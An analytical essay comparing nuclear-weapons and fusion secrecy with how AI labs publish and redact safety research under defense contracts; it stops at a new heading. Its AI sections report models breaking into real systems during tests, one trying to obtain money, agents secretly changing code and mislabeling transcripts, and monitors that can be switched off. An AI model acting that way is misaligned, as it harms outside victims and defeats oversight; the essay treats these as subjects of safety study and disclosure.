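Most academic cryptographers could turn down the NSA because they worked outside the government, but nuclear scientists rarely had that choice. During the Second World War the US government took over almost all American research on atomic energy, and after 1946 the born-secret rule covered new work on weapons. Safety research continued inside the secret program, and some of it was excellent. But officials took years to act on some of the findings and kept others from the public for reasons that had little to do with security.

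### Fission papers, 1939 and 1940

The physicists started the secrecy themselves. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process that physicists soon named fission. If each split released two or more neutrons, those might split more atoms in a chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible. By March 1939 two teams at Columbia University, one under Enrico Fermi and the other under the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, had found that uranium did release extra neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep this from German physicists. Fermi preferred to publish but agreed to follow the majority.

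The plan failed within weeks. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists accepted a voluntary ban on publishing, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had published an American letter on the subject, submitted before all of its authors' colleagues had joined the agreement. Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year, although a few held papers back.

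In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication, and journal editors began to send it their papers on fission. Weart, a historian of physics, says censorship took more than a year from the first attempt to become fairly complete. Even then there were lapses, such as a June 1940 paper in the *Physical Review* by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on element 93, which pointed the way to plutonium. British scientists protested its publication. TIME later reported that the journal had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

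A halt in publication can hint at secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked for American responses to a discovery he had published and noticed that papers on fission had stopped. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too. If an AI lab regularly published research on deception in its models and then stopped, its rivals might also draw conclusions.

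### The graphite measurements

The best-known result that physicists withheld was about graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so they split uranium more easily, and a good moderator absorbs very few neutrons. In 1940, as Smyth describes, Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson improved their measurements of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The results suggested that pure graphite would work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish them, and Fermi lost his temper but reluctantly agreed.

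In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg, using a large sphere of graphite in a tank of water, and got more than twice Fermi's value. His graphite probably contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work. The German program relied on heavy water instead, nearly all of it from a single plant in Norway, and never had enough.

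*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the boldest version of this story. He writes that the Germans could not catch the error because Fermi had kept quiet, and that the mistake "ultimately doomed" their effort. He concludes that AI labs should guard their algorithms far more closely. Arvin Quist, an expert on classification whom Mark and Scher quote, is more cautious. He thinks the German program might have gone significantly differently if its scientists had seen the American figures.

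There are good reasons to doubt that the withheld paper mattered so much. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result. According to the historian Mark Walker, army officials understood that very pure graphite might work but expected heavy water to be cheaper. Early in 1942 the army concluded that nobody would build a bomb in time to affect the war, and the program stayed small. Fermi's figure would probably have saved the Germans some trouble, but they would still have lacked the factories, money and people that the Americans had.

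The episode is better evidence that secrecy can leave errors uncorrected. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, who had fled from Joliot's laboratory to Cambridge, overestimated carbon's neutron absorption much as Bothe did. The Allies corrected this mistake only because they shared Fermi's secret figure with each other and could check against it. Bothe had no access to that figure, so his error remained. Competing AI labs that withheld safety results would need some similar way to share them with each other, or each would be stuck with its own mistakes.

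Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the researcher Katja Grace judged the overall success of Szilard's campaign limited or ambiguous at best. Grace adds that the campaign probably helped bring about the stricter censorship that followed.

### One-point safety

Inside the bomb program, the most obvious safety problem was that a weapon might go off by accident. In most nuclear weapons, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium. Detonating the explosive at several points at once squeezes the core evenly and sets off the weapon. In a plane crash, the explosive might detonate only where something struck it. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at a single point almost certainly won't cause a nuclear explosion.

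In 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set a numerical safety standard for nuclear weapons. If the explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon's basic design has to meet this standard without relying on an added safety device. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints the standard.

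Secret research had already done much to make this possible. During a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, physicists at Los Alamos worried that some existing designs were not one-point safe. They ran about three dozen experiments that released almost no nuclear energy and used the results to check the designs. The public learned the details only in the 1980s. The physicists don't seem to have needed outside help to notice or investigate the problem.

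The high explosive in a one-point-safe weapon can still scatter plutonium over a town. One-point safety also gives no protection if a wiring fault fires all the detonators together, as they are supposed to fire in war. Walske therefore set limits for electrical accidents too. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in each accident.

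### What the Sandia engineers found

Sandia, the laboratory in Albuquerque that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, had to work out how to meet those limits. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the high explosive in all four of its hydrogen bombs detonated and spread plutonium across the ice. Sandia set up a safety department under Bill Stevens that year. A group under Stan Spray burned, crushed and short-circuited weapon parts to see what would happen.

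In a fire, the plastics that insulated the circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity. Current could then flow between circuits that were supposed to be separate, so an engineer could learn very little from a wiring diagram about what a burning bomb would do.

The engineers also tried to use a computer to list every way a weapon's circuits could fail. To spare a contractor the burden of security procedures, they drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches much like those of an early nuclear weapon, and called the project HOTPOINT. The analysis found far too many possible failures to study one by one, but the disguise worked. AI researchers could use a similar one by recreating a fault from a classified system in a public model, if the classification guide allowed it.

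Since nobody could predict everything a damaged weapon might do, Stevens's department designed one small region of it to be predictable. The engineers enclosed the parts that fire the detonators in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from an operator, and the other closes when it senses motion that matches the weapon's expected flight.

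In an accident, each strong link has less than one chance in a thousand of failing. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is below one in a million, which meets Walske's limit. But an extremely hot fire might defeat both switches at once. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire then disables the weapon before the switches can fail.

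They had the basic idea by mid-1969 and briefed the Pentagon on it in 1970. Sandia could also act fast on its own designs. When tests showed that a circuit board in a new weapon, the W72, might short-circuit, managers immediately urged the AEC to stop production and recall the five or so weapons already built. Engineers then added fuses to fix the fault.

The safety reviews also recorded dissent. Committees of military officers and one civilian from the AEC reviewed each weapon system, and the rules required their reports to include minority views. Members filed about 50 of these between 1960 and 1975, and more than 90 percent came from the AEC civilian. In one review that began in 1970, Richard Shay of the AEC warned that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the metal shields around a Polaris missile's launch circuits and cause a launch. His allies on the committee dropped the objection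 after the Navy offered some changes, but Shay persisted and demonstrated how easily someone could get through the shield. The Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on better protection.

### The long delay

Sandia had much less success with the thousands of older weapons that the military already held. Bob Peurifoy became its director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that many of the bombs the Air Force kept on aircraft ready for immediate takeoff needed the new safety system. When his staff presented the plan to Sandia's top managers in February 1974, two vice presidents objected. They said the plan would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. The other managers went along with them.

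Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took their warning to the general in charge of weapons in Washington, who also did nothing. In November 1974 Fowler put the warning in a letter. He recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replace four more. Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused "fireworks", because officials could no longer claim that nobody had told them.

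Spray spent the next 15 years showing burned circuit boards to visitors and officials. Stevens estimated that more than 5,000 people from outside Sandia saw the briefings. New weapons had the safety system from 1977, but the military was slow to change old ones. In 1985 a presidential task group called it "distressing" that nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984, even though experts had identified the fixes in 1973. Three years later another review, led by Gordon Moe, warned that attention to safety had waned.

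The breakthrough came in 1989, when Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Glenn told the energy secretary, who raised the matter with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. In the spring of 1990, Peurifoy was a key source for a series of articles on weapon safety in *The Washington Post*. That May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials assured senators that every weapon was now safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories cast doubt on that assurance at the same hearing.

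The scientists who testified all recommended taking one nuclear missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers on alert. Both departments appeared surprised, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Roanoke Times (1990). Cheney temporarily withdrew the missiles from the bombers in June, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists with security clearances for an independent review. Sidney Drell led the panel, which included John Foster and Charles Townes. They reported in December 1990, and a journal published part of their report as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990). The panel discussed particular weapons in a classified section but wrote bluntly in the public part.

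Only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the modern electrical safety system, and the rest did not meet the standards of 1968. Some of the earlier safety calculations were also wrong. For decades, physicists had simulated accidental explosions in two dimensions because their computers couldn't handle three. In the late 1980s, faster computers made three-dimensional simulations possible, and these showed that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed. Cleared experts at two competing laboratories had used the best methods available to them, and outsiders would have faced the same computing limits.

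The panel blamed the Cold War's priorities for the delays. The military wanted the most powerful warhead for a given weight, and safer materials made that harder. Insensitive high explosive, which is very unlikely to detonate in a crash or fire, has about two-thirds of the energy of the ordinary kind, so a warhead needs more of it. Designers of the W88 warhead for the Trident submarine missile left it out in 1983 and placed the warheads close to a rocket stage whose fuel could detonate.

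Drell and his colleagues also found conflicts of interest in the safety reviews, because most committee members reported to the service that would use the weapon. They proposed "Red Teams" of experts from outside each design team, who would look for faults and could go directly to the two cabinet secretaries if others ignored them. The House Armed Services Committee panel wrote that in a dispute, the burden should be on proving a weapon safe, not on proving it dangerous.

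The people in charge knew about the hazard despite the secrecy, since thousands of them had seen the burned boards. But secrecy kept voters, journalists and most of Congress from asking why those people had done so little, so an official who put off an expensive repair ran almost no political risk. The changes of 1990 came soon after the press and an open hearing took up the subject, which suggests that publicity helped.

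The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Cold War was ending at the same time and the military could more easily do without some weapons. Glenn had also carried the warning to the energy secretary before the newspapers did. The panel praised the government for quickly fixing a serious hazard in its nuclear artillery shells. Even the older weapons never caused the disaster that Peurifoy feared. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called their record of avoiding nuclear explosions perfect. By the mid-1990s, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government had dealt with most of the panel's concerns, largely by retiring weapons. (The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the weapons program.)

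Part of this history is still secret. Stevens, the head of the Sandia department, wrote a long history of its work, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). He had planned to circulate it fairly widely within the weapons program, but it was so detailed that the full version had to be classified. The shorter version leaves out how certain disputes ended.

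### Fusion before and after 1958

Governments closed off nuclear fusion research and later reopened it. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as a hydrogen bomb does. A fusion power plant would have to hold a gas at many millions of degrees without letting it touch the walls. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began serious work on fusion power around 1950 and kept it secret. Officials worried about its connection to the hydrogen bomb. They also expected a working reactor to emit many neutrons, which a government could use to make plutonium.

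By the mid-1950s a fusion reactor looked much harder to build, and so less useful to a military. Governments also liked showing off peaceful uses of atomic energy. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb program, surprised his hosts at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory, with a lecture on Soviet fusion experiments. Britain and the United States relaxed their own secrecy rules in stages. They had released nearly all their research on confining hot gas with magnets by September 1958, when scientists from many countries met in Geneva. There the scientists discovered that all three countries had tried many of the same designs and run into the same instabilities.

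Britain had made an embarrassing mistake that January. Harwell announced that its machine ZETA was producing neutrons, probably from fusion in the hot gas, and its director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 percent certain of this. Lyman Spitzer, who ran the American project at Princeton, doubted that any known process could heat the gas so quickly. Basil Rose, a physicist at Harwell, then measured the neutrons' energies, which should have been the same in opposite directions if heat had caused the fusion. They differed, so electric fields must have accelerated a small number of particles into the others. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

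Openness was partly responsible for that, because the announcement drew criticism from outside the laboratory. But Rose worked for Harwell and might well have found the error in secret. Kurchatov had also warned about false neutrons of this kind in a lecture at the same site two years earlier, but his warning didn't prevent the mistake.

The exchange with the Soviet Union ten years later was more impressive. In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich reported that a Soviet machine called T-3 had heated its gas to about ten million degrees and held it far longer than Western machines could. T-3 was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber with a strong current running through the gas. Western physicists were skeptical because the Soviet team had inferred the temperature from the gas's magnetic properties, and a few unusually fast electrons could have distorted the figure.

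Artsimovich invited a British team to measure the temperature with a laser. In 1969 physicists from the Culham laboratory brought several tons of equipment to Moscow and fired laser pulses into the gas. Electrons scatter the light, and faster electrons spread its wavelengths more, so the spread gives the temperature. The British confirmed the Soviet figures and published them in *Nature* that November. Princeton soon converted its main machine into a tokamak, and laboratories around the world built others.

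Soviet scientists would not have persuaded their rivals with a favorable report alone, but a British team with its own instrument persuaded them within months, even though the two countries had missiles aimed at each other. An AI lab that claims to have a reliable method for detecting deception is in Artsimovich's position. It will have trouble convincing anyone if it has tried the method only on a model on a classified network.

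The US opened up fusion research in 1958 but kept much of its work on laser fusion secret until 1993, because the way the lasers compress their fuel has a lot in common with the design of a hydrogen bomb.

### Results that officials held back

In 1957 the AEC published a study estimating that the worst accident at a nuclear power plant could kill about 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, and Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew a law that limited what companies would owe after an accident. The AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the study. Officials hoped that safety improvements would lower the estimates.

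The new estimates were far worse, because a larger reactor contains more radioactive material. They ran as high as 45,000 deaths, with contamination over an area that might be the size of Pennsylvania. The AEC never finished or published the report. In June 1965 its chairman told Congress, without giving the figures, that accidents had become less likely but could have worse consequences than the 1957 study estimated. The AEC released the working papers in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

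The government had never classified this study. Brookhaven's scientists were studying civilian power plants, and the AEC chose not to publish their findings. It had a fair objection to the numbers, which were for an accident in which the safety systems failed and the weather was bad. Nobody could yet say how likely that was, so a figure of 45,000 deaths might mislead people. But the AEC had published the smaller 1957 estimate despite the same problem.

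The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 shows how open review can improve such work. It estimated the odds of an accident as well as the damage. To do this it used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through every combination of failures that could cause it. Engineers had developed fault trees for missiles and nuclear weapons, and Sandia's software for them helped with the study, so some safety methods did pass from secret programs into public ones. Because the government published the study, outside scientists could examine it, and they found that it greatly understated its own uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

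The AEC used actual classification to protect itself in an earlier case. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. This was safety research to learn how fast the body gets rid of plutonium, so that doctors could estimate from a worker's urine how much he had absorbed. In an April 1947 memorandum on behalf of the AEC, Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote that no document on human experiments should be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he directed that such documents be classified as secret.

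He gave no military reason. The memorandum became public in 1994, when a presidential commission was investigating radiation experiments. It is unusually direct evidence, since officials who hide something embarrassing seldom write down why. Obama's order on classification now forbids classifying information to hide embarrassment. But someone has to see a document to notice that an official has broken the rule, and this memorandum took 47 years to become public.

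### Sharing weapon locks with rivals

The United States has sometimes wanted its enemies to have better safety technology. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without a code from higher command. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would install its own, because without them one Soviet officer acting alone might start a war.

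But they kept the engineering secret. A detailed design might help a thief get past the lock, and it would reveal something about the weapon around it. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because it feared giving away too much about American weapons. After 2001 the US gave Pakistan equipment and training to help guard its arsenal, but again withheld the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that the Americans might install a hidden way to disable their bombs.

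Hatz summarizes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's explanation of these cases. The more complex a safety technology is, the more closely engineers from both sides have to work together to transfer it, and the more each side risks exposing. This cooperation takes trust, which rivals usually lack. McNaughton could pass on the basic idea in a speech. Similarly, a government could announce that it requires a reliable shutdown control on its military AI systems and encourage rivals to do the same, while keeping the details of its own control secret.

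### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many purposes while a nuclear weapon has one, that software is hard to detect, that private groups do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because learning why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI can be just as helpful as finding one that would.

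Ownership is probably the most important difference between the nuclear programs and AI. The US government owned the weapons, paid for the laboratories and controlled most of the information, so it could make the whole field secret on its own. AI companies own their models and pay for most of their safety research, so the ownership test in Obama's order prevents officials from classifying most of that work. The nuclear cases are therefore a better guide to what might happen inside an AI company's classified projects than to what might happen to the whole field.

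Bomb makers also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and very hard to produce. Governments could slow the spread of weapons by controlling these materials even after the basic science had leaked. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who steals a copy and has enough computers can run the model. That is a strong reason to protect weights, but a much weaker reason to restrict a paper on why models mislead their users, because the paper doesn't contain the weights.

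Only a few hundred people knew enough to challenge the AEC on weapon safety, and nearly all of them worked for it or its contractors. By contrast, thousands of researchers study AI models at universities, nonprofits and competing companies. They can look for faults in commercial models, but only cleared staff would know of a fault that comes from training on secret data. Those staff would be in roughly the same position as Peurifoy and Spray.

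AI safety researchers working in secret would have an advantage over nuclear weapons engineers. Companies replace their models every few months, while a bomb can stay in service for decades, so a flawed model might be retired before a dispute about it was settled. But engineers often stayed at Sandia for their whole careers, and Peurifoy kept up his campaign for more than 15 years. AI researchers change jobs much more often, and when someone who has been pressing for a repair leaves, her colleagues may not care about it as much.

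## What defense-linked labs publish and withhold so far

The labs' public output has not shrunk so far, either since their Pentagon contracts of mid-2025 or since OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to supply classified networks in the first half of 2026. This suggests that defense work is not yet making safety research secret. The labs do withhold some safety work, but they mostly cite commercial reasons or concerns about misuse. The best-documented case of suppressed papers, at Google DeepMind, became public three months before Google signed its 2025 AI contract with the Pentagon.

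### Papers before and after the contracts

The most useful count of safety publications is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The count covers technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks, including work on interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. It excludes model cards and research aimed mainly at making models more capable.

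| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together the labs published 39 of these papers in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026, a pace that would give about 55 for the full year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published less in 2025 than in 2024. The contracts may not be the cause, because DeepMind's decline began in 2024 and both companies published faster in early 2026 than in 2025.

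These numbers are so small that publishing a few papers in January instead of December would change the conclusion. The people compiling the count also changed in July 2025, the month of the Pentagon's contracts with four of the labs. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a project called AI Lab Watch, compiled the entries up to then, and the institute's staff added the later ones. If the staff included papers that he would have left out, the totals could hide a real fall in publication.

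xAI had published no such research before it took on defense work, so it had nothing to cut. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai also score zero, and neither sells to the Pentagon.

A rougher estimate, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), looks at safety's share of each lab's output. Its author had a language model sort the titles of 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 DeepMind papers, all published by the end of 2025. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Anthropic has published a growing number of safety papers, so its share may have fallen because it began to publish much more about its products.

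A better test would be to repeat *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) in 2027. The study used 1,178 safety and reliability papers to compare leading AI companies with universities. Its data run from January 2020 to March 2025, ending just before the contracts. The researchers published their code, so someone could compare the periods before and after the contracts using the same method.

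A lab could also publish as many papers as before but leave out anything useful. Some examples suggest that this hasn't happened, though they can't establish a trend. In December 2025, five months after Google's contract, DeepMind's interpretability team explained publicly why it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turning to more practical goals. In 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its own coding agents with a second model that reads their entire reasoning. The same year, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, working partly through an Anthropic fellowship, published simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts.

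More safety work came out after the institute's count ended. Gurnee and co-authors published work on models' internal representations in July, and Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors published work on automated alignment research in August. OpenAI released a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra in September, about six months after its agreement for classified networks.

### Reports on models and accidents

Companies also publish safety findings in system cards, or model cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Google's worst lapse came before its Pentagon contract. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in March 2025 and published a six-page one three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Meta promised more disclosure in April 2026, saying it would publish a safety report with every frontier release, including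 its reasons for judging the remaining risks acceptable.

Anthropic publishes more than a card for each model. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models and safeguards as a whole, and the company plans a new edition every three to six months. The February edition includes an alignment assessment of Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers. A lab with defense customers can therefore publish at least something about the alignment of a model it built for them, though this assessment takes up at most two of the report's about one hundred pages.

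In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged that it knows less about how outside users, including major governments, use its models than about its own use of them. The Future of Life Institute says that when reporters asked Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. A lab can't publish a failure that its customer never tells it about. Such failures wouldn't appear in any list of redactions, because nobody at the lab decided to withhold them.

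The August edition was much less flattering to Anthropic. In it, the company disclosed that for eleven months the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", because it hadn't considered those platforms at the time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found almost all of the 186 pages new and was impressed that the company had disclosed so much, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

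Anthropic has less choice about disclosing some accidents. On July 30 it reported three incidents, found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic (2026) later described a fourth, which the first search had missed and staff found while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published questions that the congressman said the company hadn't fully answered, including what the models' reasoning showed and how one of them had tried to obtain money.

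OpenAI, which did have an agreement for classified networks, also published a detailed account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face. This is evidence that military suppliers do not generally stay silent about such incidents. But all of these incidents had outside victims who could have gone to the press themselves, which gave the labs a reason to disclose them. If a model misbehaved on a classified network and harmed nobody outside it, the lab would not face that pressure.

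### Redactions in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain the clearest public record of what a lab removes and why. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic redacted text that could help people misuse the model, as well as commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify releasing it. METR read the unredacted version and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

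The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR (2026) found these labels mostly accurate. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better.

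Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover all of its agents, and there are simple ways to switch it off. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the company said in August that it left the specific weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. If a future model learned from the web how to evade its monitors, the monitors would be less useful. This safety reason for secrecy would apply even to a lab with no military customers.

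Another omission from the August report is harder to defend. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft with internal records. Claude objected that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about model alignment. It wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". The Next Web's article on the objection gives no reason for the redaction. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but without its published comments outsiders wouldn't know how significant the missing incident was.

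Claude was in use on classified networks in October 2025, but by April 2026 the Pentagon was trying to remove it. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview still gives the same two reasons for redaction as the pilot report, in slightly different words. If the Pentagon had been behind the earlier redactions, one might expect the stated reasons to change once its relationship with Anthropic broke down.

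But these redactions probably couldn't reveal that classified work exists. Anthropic shows the unredacted text broadly to its technical employees and to some outside reviewers. Most of these readers presumably have no clearance, so the text shouldn't contain classified information. A classified finding would be missing from both versions, with no redaction to mark the omission. Anthropic's policy also allows it to withhold material from external reviewers where the law forbids disclosure, which would cover classified results.

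The other labs' policies allow similar omissions. OpenAI permits redactions for security or proprietary reasons, and Meta permits them to protect trade secrets or as appropriate under law. Of the five companies, only xAI lists national security as a ground, alongside public safety and intellectual property. Its policy dates from August 20, 2025, five weeks after its Pentagon contract was announced. The wording may reflect that contract, but "national security" could also cover instructions for making a weapon, which any lab would want to remove. The policy permits such redactions but doesn't require them, and xAI has published too little to show whether it makes them.

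### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind never released some papers.

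Some of the withheld work was close to safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* quotes scientists as saying that DeepMind had held back papers in which Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Studying a model's weaknesses is part of evaluating it, and the results matter to its users. DeepMind replied that its new process told researchers early what they could publish, and that the company still released hundreds of papers a year.

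The scientists blamed competition. Investors had worried that Google was losing its lead to OpenAI, and managers didn't want to help rivals or embarrass Gemini. That February, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so its interest in defense work was already growing. But a military customer would have had little reason to suppress a paper about ChatGPT's faults.

The evidence since then is mixed. DeepMind published seven safety papers in the first five months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. But *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reported in January 2026 that safety researchers its author knew at DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get permission to publish. This report is secondhand and vague, but it concerns safety research specifically, which the 2025 reports mostly did not. Commercial pressure has also continued. By August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had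 missed three release deadlines, according to Fortune (2026), and the company was in a public fight with its staff over defense contracts. If DeepMind published less in 2027, either commercial pressure or the fight over defense contracts could be the reason.

### Telling the two causes apart

The known cases of withheld safety work since 2025 have several different causes:

| Material | Who withheld it | Reason given |
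|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers, reported in 2025 | Google DeepMind | Competition, according to staff |
| Passages in sabotage and alignment reports, October 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic | Misuse or commercial sensitivity |
| Weaknesses in monitoring, August 2026 | Anthropic | Keeping them out of search indexes and training data |
| One complete incident, August 2026 | Anthropic | None in The Next Web's account |
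| Model assessments, from June 2026 | CAISI | Reported instruction from administration officials |
| Findings about encryption in use, December 2026 | Unnamed AI companies and the NSA | None stated; apparently security |

The government was involved in the last two cases. A defense contract does not seem to have been the cause in either, since CAISI is a public agency and the NSA became interested because of what the models had discovered.

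Timing is the simplest way to distinguish commercial secrecy from defense secrecy. DeepMind's restrictions and the late model card both came before Google's Pentagon contract, so the contract can't have caused them. Research takes months to become a paper, so a change after a contract would be harder to interpret. Most of the work published by May 2026 probably began before OpenAI's February agreement for classified networks, so even a complete ban on publishing new work from then on might have had little effect on the count.

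The topics missing from a lab's published research can also help show why it withheld them. A company worried about competitors would hide efficient training methods and unflattering comparisons with rival products. One worried about a military customer would be more likely to stop writing about refusals of military requests, failures on intelligence or targeting tasks, or ways to trick a model running on a government network. If OpenAI kept publishing on deception but stopped publishing on refusals, competition would be a poor explanation. Cyber evaluations are less useful for this comparison because a lab might withhold them for commercial or military reasons, or to avoid helping criminals.

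A lab's stated reasons for withholding text deserve some weight when an outsider such as METR has read that text. Otherwise they are weaker evidence, because a company may call something proprietary rather than admit that a customer asked it to keep quiet, and the contract might forbid it to mention the request.

Before 2026 Anthropic had the closest ties to classified work, and its safety papers rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. DeepMind, whose Gemini was not yet on classified networks, published fewer papers and had the publication embargo. If classified work were the main cause of secrecy, we would expect the opposite. But Anthropic was also growing quickly and might have published even more without its government work. The comparison would also be more convincing if there were more labs.

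The labs' positions have since partly reversed. OpenAI and Google now supply classified networks, while the Pentagon has shut Anthropic out of its contracts. Meta wasn't among the eight companies in the May agreements, although it has let US defense agencies use its models since late 2024. If defense work suppresses publication, OpenAI and Google should fall behind Anthropic and Meta in publishing over the next year or so, particularly on subjects that matter to the military. A decline at all four would suggest that competition is the cause.

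Even that comparison would miss research that nobody planned to publish. Labs don't list their internal studies, so outsiders can't tell what fraction of the work gets published. The public learned about DeepMind's embargo because seven current and former scientists described it to a newspaper. Someone with a clearance could tell a reporter that the rules were too strict, but could be prosecuted for revealing which findings the rules had kept secret. Defense secrecy would therefore probably lead to fewer such accounts than commercial secrecy, even if it became just as common.

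## Which safety findings are better kept secret

Publishing some safety findings would do harm even if the lab had no military customers. If a model being tested writes correct instructions for making a dangerous virus, almost nobody would want the transcript online. There is less reason to keep secret a training method that makes models less likely to lie, because the people who most want it are trying to build safer systems. Anyone who argues for secrecy therefore has to say which findings they mean. Computer security specialists have been arguing about which findings to keep secret for longer than AI researchers have.

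### Swire's hidden pit

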